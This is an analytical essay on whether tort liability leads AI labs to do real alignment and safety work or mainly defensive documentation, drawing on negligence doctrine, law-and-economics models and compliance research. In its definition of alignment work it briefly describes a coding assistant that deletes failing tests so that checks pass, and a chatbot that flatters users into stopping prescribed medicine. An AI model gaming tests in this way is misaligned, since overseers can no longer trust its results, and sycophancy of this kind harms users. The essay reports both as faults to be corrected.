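# Does tort liability lead AI labs to invest in alignment or only in documentation?

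## How the threat of a lawsuit is supposed to change what engineers do

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever caused it and recover money. It applies to harm from artificial intelligence, as it does to car crashes and botched operations, without any need for a new statute. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, therefore have tort exposure, meaning the damages, settlements, legal costs and bad publicity they can expect from civil suits over harm they cause.

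The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: compensating victims, deterring harmful conduct, and punishing people who wrongfully injure others. Deterrence is the most relevant to AI safety. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. It also has a reason to look careful, because a file of test reports and sign-offs may help it in court whether or not the tests made its AI system any safer.

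The relevant law is mostly American, and state judges have made most of it case by case. It matters more for AI than for products such as medicines, because regulators have so far done little about AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls current oversight of the most capable models "anemic" and expects tort law to govern most of their risks until stronger oversight arrives.

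### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The plaintiff (the person who sues) must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

A duty of care is rarely hard to establish when someone suffers physical injury or loses property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, customer or not. But courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan argues that if a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a shopper, the shopper has no negligence claim against the developer under existing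 doctrine. When nobody can sue over a harm, tort liability gives the company no incentive to prevent it.

Breach means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. California judges tell jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. This leaves much to the jurors' judgment, so expert witnesses and industry practice help them decide. Courts treat a failure to follow the industry's own safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while complying with regulations is usually not enough by itself for a company to avoid liability, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain.

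The plaintiff must also show damage of a kind the courts recognise, and that the breach caused it. This means showing that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the connection between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated harm of that sort. With AI, the first part can be hard to prove. Suppose a company skipped a round of testing and its chatbot later gave someone dangerous medical advice. The plaintiff has to show both that the chatbot caused the injury and that the missing tests would have changed something, for instance by exposing the flaw or delaying the launch. Nobody can trace that second link through a neural network. Ramakrishnan thinks this obstacle is smaller than it looks, because judges often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

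Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it did everything a reasonable company would have done. Courts apply this rule mainly to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals, and they are reluctant to add others.

Products liability covers harm from a product that is defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective at the time, and that the defect caused an injury. Consumer advocates defend strong rules of this kind partly because they give manufacturers an incentive to make safe products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, which means that the seller is liable if a cracked bottle injures someone, however good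 its factory is. In design cases, many courts weigh the risks of the design against its usefulness, which comes close to asking whether the designer was careless.

Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a "product." A federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot does, but no state court has clearly resolved the question for software in general. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law carry weight with judges, is drafting principles for physical harm from AI in a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. When the project began in 2024, its reporter, Mark Geistfeld, said that there was not yet enough case law to restate. AI companies therefore have to guess what liability rule they are responding to.

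### What happens in a lawsuit

Much of the pressure a lawsuit puts on a company comes before any verdict. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant internal records, such as emails, chat messages, test results and drafts of risk assessments. Employees may also have to answer questions under oath. This matters a great deal for AI because discovery is one of the few ways for outsiders to see the practices of frontier developers, which *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes as often highly opaque. It also means that if an engineer writes down a worry about a model, a plaintiff may later use it as evidence against the company.

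Privilege is the main exception to discovery. It covers confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice and work that lawyers commission for a lawsuit. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a failed safety test simply by telling its lawyer about it. But privilege can influence who runs an investigation and who receives the report.

Most viable claims end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the case. Settlements save both sides the cost and risk of a trial. They also slow the development of the law, because a case that settles produces no ruling for other companies to learn from. The size of a settlement depends on how both sides think a jury would have reacted to the documents.

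Ordinary damages compensate for harm, so a defendant who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a house owes $3,000. Courts award punitive damages on top of that for malicious or reckless conduct. An accident usually becomes recklessness when the defendant knew of the danger. A company whose managers shipped a product despite a danger its own staff had documented may therefore owe far more than one that never noticed the danger, which may owe only compensation. Ramakrishnan warns that a record of diligent testing can thus serve as proof both that the company took reasonable care and that it knew of the danger.

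### The deterrence argument

The economic case for liability starts with expected cost. In an example from Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), a risk-neutral company treats a 10% chance of a $100,000 judgment like a certain bill of $10,000. If a precaution costs less than the amount it takes off that bill, a company that cares only about money buys it.

Shavell works through an accident that would cause a loss of 100 units, with three possible levels of care.

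| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected loss | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Cost of care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society, because it costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected loss, while going from moderate to high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2 more. With no liability, the injurer ignores the victims' losses and takes no care. Under strict liability, it pays for both care and every accident, so it bears the full amount in the "Total" row and picks moderate care, at 13. Under negligence, suppose the court sets the standard at moderate care. An injurer that meets the standard spends 3 and owes nothing more, while one that takes no care expects to pay 15, so the injurer again picks moderate care.

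Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *h* the harm. The socially best *x* minimizes *x + p(x)h*. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that strict liability and negligence both lead the injurer to that level, a result Shavell credits to a 1973 proof by the economist John Brown. The two rules give different results when the assumptions are relaxed, and scholars disagree about which suits AI better. One assumption is that a court applying negligence can observe the care the injurer took. If it can't observe some part of that care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, it can't include that part in the standard, and the injurer has no legal reason to supply the right amount. Much of what AI engineers do is similarly hard for a court to observe.

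Judges had reached something like the economists' test by a more practical route. In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving her empty. Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), wrote that the answer turned on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. A precaution is due when

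*B < P × L*.

The harbour was crowded and busy, an attendant was cheap, and Hand held that the owner should have had one aboard during working hours.

This example applies the formula to an AI system, using invented numbers. A developer is about to release an agent that runs small businesses' finances. Its staff estimate a 2% chance that within a year the agent, told to raise cash, will break into other people's bank accounts and do $40 million of damage. The expected loss is 2% of $40 million, or $800,000. A month of further testing and retraining would cost $300,000 and cut the chance to 1%, which removes $400,000 of expected loss. That is more than the month costs, so a developer that skips it is negligent by Hand's test. A second month, at the same cost, would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% and remove only $200,000 of expected loss, so the test doesn't require it.

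The second month also shows how easy the formula is to misuse. The expected loss remaining after the first month is $400,000, so someone who compared that figure with the $300,000 cost of the second month would order the extra testing. The right comparison is between that cost and the loss the extra testing would prevent. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the one modern theorists use. Jurors aren't given the formula, and even if they were, an AI developer could seldom supply a reliable value for *P*.

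A larger gap between the formula and the company's own calculation is that Hand's *L* includes the harm to everyone, whereas the company cares about what it will pay. If only a quarter of the victims would trace their losses to the agent and win compensation, the developer's expected bill for doing nothing falls from $800,000 to $200,000, and the first month of testing no longer saves more than it costs. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, identifies this problem as a basic weakness of liability, along with the chance that the injurer can't afford the full damages. It seems serious for AI, because if a criminal steals someone's bank password with a model's help, the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

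### From the courtroom to the engineer

A court orders the company to pay, so the judgment can influence the engineer who could have prevented the harm only through several other people.

The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, usually estimates its legal exposure and tells the leadership how to reduce it. In Ramakrishnan's account of how this could help, the general counsel can argue that, under a negligence rule, matching or exceeding best practice in testing and safeguards offers some protection against a ruinous judgment. That argument could plausibly lead to safer systems, but it is an equally good reason to keep careful proof of having followed best practice.

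If the company has liability insurance, its insurer can also encourage care, by charging a lower premium for it or making it a condition of cover. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) notes that liability rules drive demand for insurance in many industries. The insurer's influence depends largely on what it knows about the company's behaviour. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) analysed insurers with and without information about their clients' behaviour and found that insurance changes the incentive to take care. An insurer that can't tell a careful lab from a careless one has to charge both the same premium.

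The board, which oversees strategy and large budgets, has to weigh a court judgment that may be years away against a rival's product that may appear next month. Finally, someone makes the release decision. Plaintiffs in several suits against OpenAI allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test the GPT-4o model before its launch in May 2024. OpenAI answered in one of the suits that it tested the model thoroughly. If the allegation is true, the engineers knew which precaution they wanted but didn't get the time for it.

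Deterrence fails if any of these steps fails. The general counsel may hear about a risk too late, the insurer may set premiums by revenue alone, or the board may treat lawsuits as a cost of doing business. In each case the lab is still exposed to tort liability, but its engineers do the same work as before.

Safety work is any effort that lowers the probability or severity of harm, whether or not a court ever sees it. Alignment work is the part of safety work that makes an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and the law intend, including the research needed to do this. For example, a coding assistant may learn to delete failing tests because its training rewarded it whenever the tests stopped failing. Engineers who find that habit and change the training so that the assistant fixes the program instead are doing alignment work. So are engineers who train a chatbot not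 to flatter its users, so that it no longer agrees with a user's decision to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Protecting the model's files from theft is also valuable safety work, but it isn't alignment work because it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

Supporters of liability expect it to lead AI companies to invest in alignment work in particular. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that companies are better placed than regulators to find the right precautions. His examples include more alignment research, more interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults. This is the deterrence argument applied to AI, and its prediction could be wrong.

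Testing whether tort liability leads AI labs to invest in alignment requires looking at how their spending changes when tort exposure rises a little. The extra money could go to alignment, other safety work, lawyers, insurance premiums, or defensive documentation, meaning records that lower the chance or cost of losing in court without lowering the chance of harm. A lab's total safety budget isn't enough to isolate this effect, because labs also spend money on alignment for other reasons, such as customers who want reliable products and researchers who fear a catastrophe. Most of that spending might continue even if nobody could sue.

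## Telling safety work apart from defensive paperwork

An activity counts as safety work if it would lower the chance or severity of harm even if no court could ever see it. Retraining a chatbot so that it stops encouraging a user's delusions qualifies, because the user benefits whether or not anyone sues. Asking a lawyer to reword last month's test summary for a future jury does not. Motive doesn't matter, so retraining the chatbot purely out of fear of a lawsuit is still safety work, while filling in a risk form that nobody reads is not, however sincere the engineer.

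Safety researchers Rae and Provan (2019) draw a similar distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They use "safety work" for anything an organisation does mainly to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the actual prevention of injury. Only activity that helps prevent injury would pass the test above. They argue that much of what organisations do in safety's name is a performance. Prevention is extremely hard to measure, so organisations offer evidence of activity instead, and a company that stopped the performance couldn't convince outsiders that it was doing enough. The performance is for customers, investors and regulators as well as courts, so useless paperwork at an AI lab wouldn't by itself show that tort liability was the cause.

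### Two responses that the usual contrast leaves out

Some records are safety work. In July 2026, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models, and that by November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools. If engineers used a written account of the incident to decide what to monitor, writing that account was safety work.

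Other companies respond to lawsuits by writing less down. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) gives an example from diversity training. A consultant had asked managers at the grocery chain Lucky Stores for examples of stereotypes, and in 1992 a court admitted their answers as evidence of discrimination. Compliance advisers later told companies to avoid discussing stereotypes in training and to draft the materials with discovery in mind. Companies continued the training without the frank discussion that might have made it useful.

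A company facing more tort exposure can respond in four ways. It can do direct safety work, which changes the system or how people use it. It can keep protective records, which reduce harm because someone acts on them. It can produce defensive documentation. Or it can practise record avoidance, which means not writing risks down so that plaintiffs can't find them.

### Hard examples

A system card describes a new model's tests and known risks, and the lab publishes it with the model. It is a protective record if someone uses it to prevent harm, for example if a hospital reads about errors in drug doses and switches that feature off. It is also protective if having to publish it made the lab run a test it would otherwise have skipped. If the model and its use would have been the same without the card, it is defensive documentation or marketing. The same distinction applies to broader policy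 documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with emerging legal requirements, while its separate Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing its most serious risks. Withdrawing the Preparedness Framework would be more likely to change what engineers do than withdrawing the Frontier Governance Framework.

Whether a pre-release evaluation that can block a release is safety work or defensive paperwork depends on what the lab does after a bad result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal safety group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A record of delayed releases or added safeguards would show that the evaluations affect the company's decisions.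 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) offers some evidence of this, since it cites early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills as one reason for concern about growing risks. But the power to block a release means little if the pass mark is so low that no model would fail.

An evaluation that can't block a release may still be safety work if engineers get the results in time to retrain the model, or if they use them after launch to watch for a known fault. If managers have already set the launch date and the results go straight into a file, the evaluation is defensive documentation.

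A warning label is safety work to the extent that it makes the people who see it behave more safely. Comparing users who saw the warning with similar users who didn't would show whether it does. A disclaimer in the terms of service saying that the company accepts no responsibility for bad advice is clearly defensive paperwork, because it would do nothing if courts didn't exist. A clause that bans dangerous uses can protect people if the company enforces it by closing accounts, though the protection then comes from the enforcement.

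A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about whether a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. A safety argument is a protective record if the staff writing it could still conclude that training should stop, and if writing it exposed gaps that someone then closed. It is defensive documentation if staff wrote it after the decision was made, in order to justify that decision.

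An age-prediction system guesses which users are children and gives them a more restricted product. Although the system is working software, whether it counts as safety work or defensive paperwork depends on how many children it identifies and whether the restricted version is less harmful to them. A company could set it to flag so few users that it would mainly be useful as evidence for the company's defense at trial.

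### When courts mistake the paperwork for care

Most of these deciding facts lie inside the company, and courts often don't look for them. Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at Berkeley, studied the consequences in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do. Employers responded with visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. As these spread, managers and lawyers came to treat them as compliance, and eventually judges did too. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues call this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that the law regulates end up shaping its meaning. This can happen without anyone being cynical, since the employer and the judge may both believe that a grievance procedure works when neither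 has checked.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, examined how this affects who wins. They sampled 1,024 federal trial and appeals court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students recorded each time a judge deferred to a structure, meaning that the judge treated it as a sign of fair treatment without seriously examining whether it worked. The article's starkest example is *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000). The employer's policy told the plaintiff to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and it didn't promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do."

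In the statistical analysis, each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee with the sample's average chance of 43%, that would mean a fall to about 20%. The drop was almost as large as when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate. By 1999, more than 35% of trial-court opinions involved deference.

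These figures don't prove that deference changed the results. A judge who has already decided for the employer may cite the grievance procedure as justification, and Krieger and colleagues admit that they can't tell from written opinions whether the deference or the decision came first. They reply that the pattern persisted when they accounted for judges' politics, and that it was strongest among liberal judges, who usually favour employees more. The study also didn't measure whether the structures worked, so some of the policies that judges failed to examine may have prevented discrimination.

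In Krawiec's theory, companies adopt compliance programmes as a calculated way to reduce their liability. American law reduces the liability of companies that can show an "effective" programme, but courts struggle to judge effectiveness, especially after something has gone wrong. The outward signs, such as a code of conduct or a training course, are easy to copy. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore adopt them, continue the misconduct and face a smaller penalty if caught. Honest companies have to adopt them too, because courts treat companies without them harshly.

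Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kind of compliance programme recommended in federal sentencing guidelines, and none showed that it deterred lawbreaking. The most recent, by Marie McKendall and two colleagues, compared companies' programmes with their violations of federal workplace-safety rules. Companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeat violations, the type that managers are most likely to know about. That could also be because companies in trouble have the most reason to set up a programme. Krawiec calls the evidence scarce and mixed, so it gives more reason to avoid assuming that such programmes work than to conclude that they are useless.

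Research on pollution suggests that commitments made for show can become real. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short) also found that self-policing facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence held only for those with clean records. AI labs seem to lack both close monitoring and the absence of an explicit threat, since regulators rarely inspect them and a lawsuit is such a threat. Discovery may partly make up for this by letting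 plaintiffs inspect what the lab did.

The problem extends beyond employers and factories. Some hospitals have adopted data-security systems largely for show, and *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns that AI companies' voluntary commitments to watermark AI-generated content carry the same risk. It argues that without enforceable standards or independent oversight, these commitments can give the appearance of safety while providing little of it.

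### The case for more documentation

Aidan Kierans and three co-authors are more hopeful. In *Catastrophic Liability* they propose that frontier developers document the capabilities they discover and the safety measures they take throughout development, and write a safety case for each major release. Independent safety boards could halt development. Outside auditors would check the work, and a federal programme would cap the liability of certified companies, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for nuclear power.

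Kierans and his co-authors base their legal argument on a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. Courts can therefore expect more than an industry usually does, and a voluntary standard can help them decide what is reasonable. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, suggests that developers plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and his co-authors argue that labs without such a plan may already be exposed to negligence claims, and good records would show which labs had one.

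Records could also help establish what caused an injury. When a doctor uses an AI tool and the patient is harmed, the plaintiff may be unable to tell whether the doctor made an error or the tool malfunctioned. Records of how the developer built and tested the tool would make that easier.

The proposal's weakness is that its evidence comes from other industries and often concerns how documentation benefits the company. For example, *Catastrophic Liability* cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that good governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and improve its access to insurance. Purely defensive records might bring the same benefits. The paper recognises this danger, citing Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures. It therefore proposes that records explain how a company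 weighed its risks and what it learned. But if auditors check only that the forms are complete, companies engaged in what Krawiec calls cosmetic compliance would also receive the liability cap.

The proposal also shows a problem with the test for safety work. Some records reduce harm only because a court might read them. A manager who has to sign a statement explaining why a known fault is acceptable may decide to fix the fault instead. The statement fails the test because the manager might sign it without thinking if no court could ever see it. A study of liability should still count the repair, which passes the test.

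### What a study would have to measure

If tort exposure rose for some labs and stayed the same for others, researchers could look for different patterns in the labs whose exposure rose.

| Measure | More safety work | More defensive documentation | More record avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | Falls | Stays about the same | Stays the same or rises |
| Design changes | Models and safeguards change | Mainly notices and disclaimers change | Few changes |
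| Spending | Research and engineering grow | Legal review and reporting grow | Legal advice grows |
| Staff time | More time finding and fixing faults | More time preparing and approving documents | More discussion by phone or in person |
| Contents of records | Faults, followed by fixes | Assurances and sign-offs | Gaps where risk assessments used to be |

The harm rate is the most direct measure, but reported harm may rise even as the product gets safer, because a well-publicised lawsuit prompts more victims to come forward. The harm rate also can't measure the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Design changes are easier to check, because researchers can run the same tests on the old and new versions of a model. Spending is harder to interpret, since one team of testers may serve both the engineers and the legal department.

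Observing staff at work can help distinguish safety work from defensive paperwork. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* that safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety, and struggled to do work on physical safety. The professionals often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. Researchers doing a similar study at an AI lab could ask staff what each evaluation is for and who will act on it.

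Public records are a poor substitute for this kind of access. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about commitments dating from 2023. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on securing weights, which could mean that their security was poor or that it was good but undisclosed.

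OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Similar access could let researchers check whether a written warning led to a fix. To learn whether liability prompted the fix, they would also need to know what the company's lawyers had advised, and the company could claim privilege over much of that advice.

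## Why a company may prefer a better record to a safer system

A company that expects lawsuits can reduce its expected bill by making harm less likely, or by making it less likely that it will have to pay when harm occurs. The substitution argument says that better paperwork is often the cheaper way to do it. It has four steps:

1. The company minimises what it spends on precautions plus what it expects to pay in liability.
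2. Its expected liability is *p(x) · q(x,d) · D*, where *x* is safety work, *d* is defensive documentation, *p* is the chance of harm, *q* is the chance that the company has to pay if harm occurs, and *D* is the damages.
3. Courts see *d* more easily than *x*.
4. A dollar spent on *d* can therefore save the company more than a dollar spent on *x*.

The basic accident model omits *q*. The injurer minimises *x + p(x)h*, and the court makes no mistakes. Under negligence, the injurer then pays if and only if it fails to take due care. Shavell points out that courts would never find anyone liable, because every injurer would meet the standard. Records would be worthless in this model, since the court would already know everything they could show. They become valuable once a court is unsure how careful the company was.

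A clean file may also help a company on causation. Ramakrishnan observes that judges relax the proof of causation when carelessness is well proved. If so, when a company makes its carelessness harder to prove, the plaintiff may also have to meet a stricter test of causation.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm next year. If it does, the company has a 60% chance of having to pay damages equal to the harm. The company's expected liability is 2% × 60% × $100 million, or $1.2 million. It is considering two measures, each costing $400,000. Engineers could retrain the system, which would cut the chance of harm to 1.5%. Or consultants could write an impressive review of the company's safety policies, which would cut the chance of having to pay to 30% without changing the system.

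The engineering would prevent $500,000 of expected harm but save the company only $300,000, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't buy it. The company buys the record because it would save $600,000. Having the record reduces what the engineering would save to $150,000, because the company then expects to pay for fewer of the accidents that the engineering would prevent.

| | Spending | Expected liability | Total cost to the company | Spending plus expected harm |
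|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | $1.2m | $1.2m | $2.0m |
| Engineering only | $0.4m | $0.9m | $1.3m | $1.9m |
| Record only | $0.4m | $0.6m | $1.0m | $2.4m |
| Both | $0.8m | $0.45m | $1.25m | $2.3m |

The last column shows the cost to society, excluding damages because they only move money from the company to the victims. The company's cheapest option, investing only in the record, has the highest cost to society.

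The result depends on how courts respond to the record. If the company has a 90% chance of paying damages regardless of what its file contains, the record saves it nothing and the engineering saves it $450,000, so it invests in the engineering. This is part of the case for strict liability.

The company would also buy the engineering if a court could verify it and gave enough credit for it. If the chance of having to pay then fell to 10%, expected liability would drop to $150,000, a saving of $1.05 million. Only $300,000 of the saving comes from making accidents rarer, and the other $750,000 comes from making a better impression on the court. The company would be willing to pay up to $1.05 million for engineering that prevents $500,000 of harm, so courts that give too much credit for visible precautions could lead companies to overinvest in them.

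Raising the damages has little effect unless the increase is large. If punitive damages doubled the bill to $200 million, the company would still buy the record and skip the engineering. The bill would have to exceed about $267 million before buying both became its cheapest option. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) reaches a related conclusion about crime, that harsher punishment doesn't necessarily deter offenders who can put effort into avoiding it.

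Some economists who have modelled this choice prefer negligence to strict liability. Deffains and Rouillon (2018), in *Economics of Liability Precaution versus Avoidance*, let the injurer influence both the chance of an accident and the chance that a court finds it liable, and conclude that only negligence is efficient. *Precaution v. avoidance* also ranks negligence higher when injurers can invest in both precaution and avoidance. One explanation is that under negligence an injurer that has taken due care owes nothing, so it has no liability to avoid. Under strict liability it still has a reason to hide its part in the accident, which the 90% example assumes it can't do. But the advantage of negligence depends on the court recognising due care, and much of it disappears if a consultant's review can pass for due care.

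### Why effort goes to what a court can see

The tendency to neglect whatever nobody measures also appears outside lawsuits. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her classes answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

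In the simplest version of the theory, a worker divides time between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and an hour on either is equally tiring. The worker will do both only if an extra hour on each pays the same. Otherwise, he would move time to the task that pays better. The unmeasured task pays nothing extra, so an employer who wants both done must pay nothing extra for the measured task either.

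Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation. The owner can easily check whether the contractor finished on time, but not whether he paid attention to detail. In their model, a bonus for punctuality leads him to put no effort into detail, so the best contract is a flat fee. They think this helps explain why bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

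For an AI lab, a lower legal bill corresponds to the bonus, and a court that gives no credit for records corresponds to the flat fee, as in the example where the company has a 90% chance of paying regardless. The comparison is imperfect because a lab can hire another lawyer without taking time from its engineers. In the worked example, even a lab with unlimited staff would decide against the engineering, because it expects to pay for only some of the accidents, so preventing them saves it less than the engineering costs.

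Shavell points out that a negligence standard leaves out any care the court can't observe, which helps identify the kinds of safety work most likely to suffer. The standard also leaves out precautions when the court can't calculate how much of them is right. Neither gap matters under strict liability, because the court only has to observe the harm. Shavell (2018) gives the example of texting while driving. Drivers who would have to pay for any accident they caused might generally not text, but under negligence they may do so because they expect it to be hard to prove.

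Both problems arise in AI development. A court can find out whether a lab ran a particular test before release, but it would struggle to tell how hard the testers tried to make the system fail. It also has no obvious way to calculate how many months of research into the system's hidden aims would have been enough.

People may create evidence even when doing so causes harm. Parchomovsky and Stein (2010), in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior*, argue that because judges and jurors can decide only on what the parties can show them, anyone who expects a dispute has a reason to produce evidence. Their examples include doctors who order unnecessary and sometimes harmful examinations to prove that they did more than their duty. If other doctors copy them, courts may come to treat the extra examinations as ordinary care, and a cautious doctor then has to do still more. Parchomovsky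 and Stein also think that better evidence makes cases cheaper to decide and decisions more accurate, and that these benefits sometimes outweigh the waste.

Krawiec argues in *Organizational Misconduct* that a thorough compliance programme, though expensive, costs far less than changing how the business operates. Companies therefore have a reason to support laws that reward such programmes, as do the lawyers, consultants and trainers who sell them. Her comparison may be less true of AI, where some fixes are cheap. Adding a filter that blocks one type of answer could cost less than having lawyers review the whole product, but retraining a large model or delaying its launch would probably cost more.

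### Can a plaintiff expose an empty record?

The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said that its GPT-4o model had passed mental-health testing, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases." A judge can read a scorecard in minutes, but it takes much more work to check the family's allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

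Plaintiffs still have good reason to investigate beyond a company's documents, since proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds on American car recalls, which found that private litigators helped to start some of them through their own investigations. Plaintiffs who had to prove that a design was too risky often hired engineers to examine it. A court can assess negligence without understanding every calculation inside a neural network. In negligence cases about cars, Ramakrishnan notes, courts consider the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the product and the overall fatality rate. Similarly, an expert hired by a plaintiff could run thousands of test conversations on a chatbot if the company had kept the version the victim used.

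Even a modest risk of exposure can make an empty record a bad investment. In the worked example, suppose the company's chance of having to pay would rise to 90% if an expert discredited the consultants' review. If the chance of that happening is more than one in six, the review costs more than it saves.

But the company still wouldn't buy the engineering. With no record, it has a 60% chance of having to pay, and the engineering would cost $400,000 but save only $300,000. Experts who discredit bad records stop the company from wasting money on them, but they don't make real precautions more profitable. Precautions become more profitable only if the court also recognises good engineering, so the defendant's experts matter as much as the plaintiff's.

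Some records are much harder to fake than others. A lab that found a fault and fixed it will have the failed test, the engineers' messages, the code changes and a later test that the system passed. The work itself produces most of these records. A lab that skipped the work would have to forge them, and its employees might have to defend them under oath. A lab can just as easily issue a general statement of commitment to safety if no one acts on it, so courts should give such statements much less weight.

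It is uncertain how much weight courts give in practice to evidence of whether a safety measure works. Judges in the employment cases that Krieger and colleagues studied often accepted grievance procedures and similar structures without asking whether they worked. Most viable cases also settle, so juries rarely hear experts argue. The threat of expert testimony can still influence a settlement, but only if the plaintiff's lawyers can afford to investigate. This dependence on funding seems to be the weakest point in the assumption that courts can assess records more easily than engineering, which may hold for a small claim but not for a well-funded suit over a death.

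### Losses that a good record doesn't prevent

A company loses customers when its product hurts people, even if it wins in court. In the worked example, suppose each accident also costs the company $50 million in lost business. The record is still worth buying, but the engineering now saves a further $400,000, just enough to cover its own cost. If the lost business is any larger, the company's cheapest option is to buy both.

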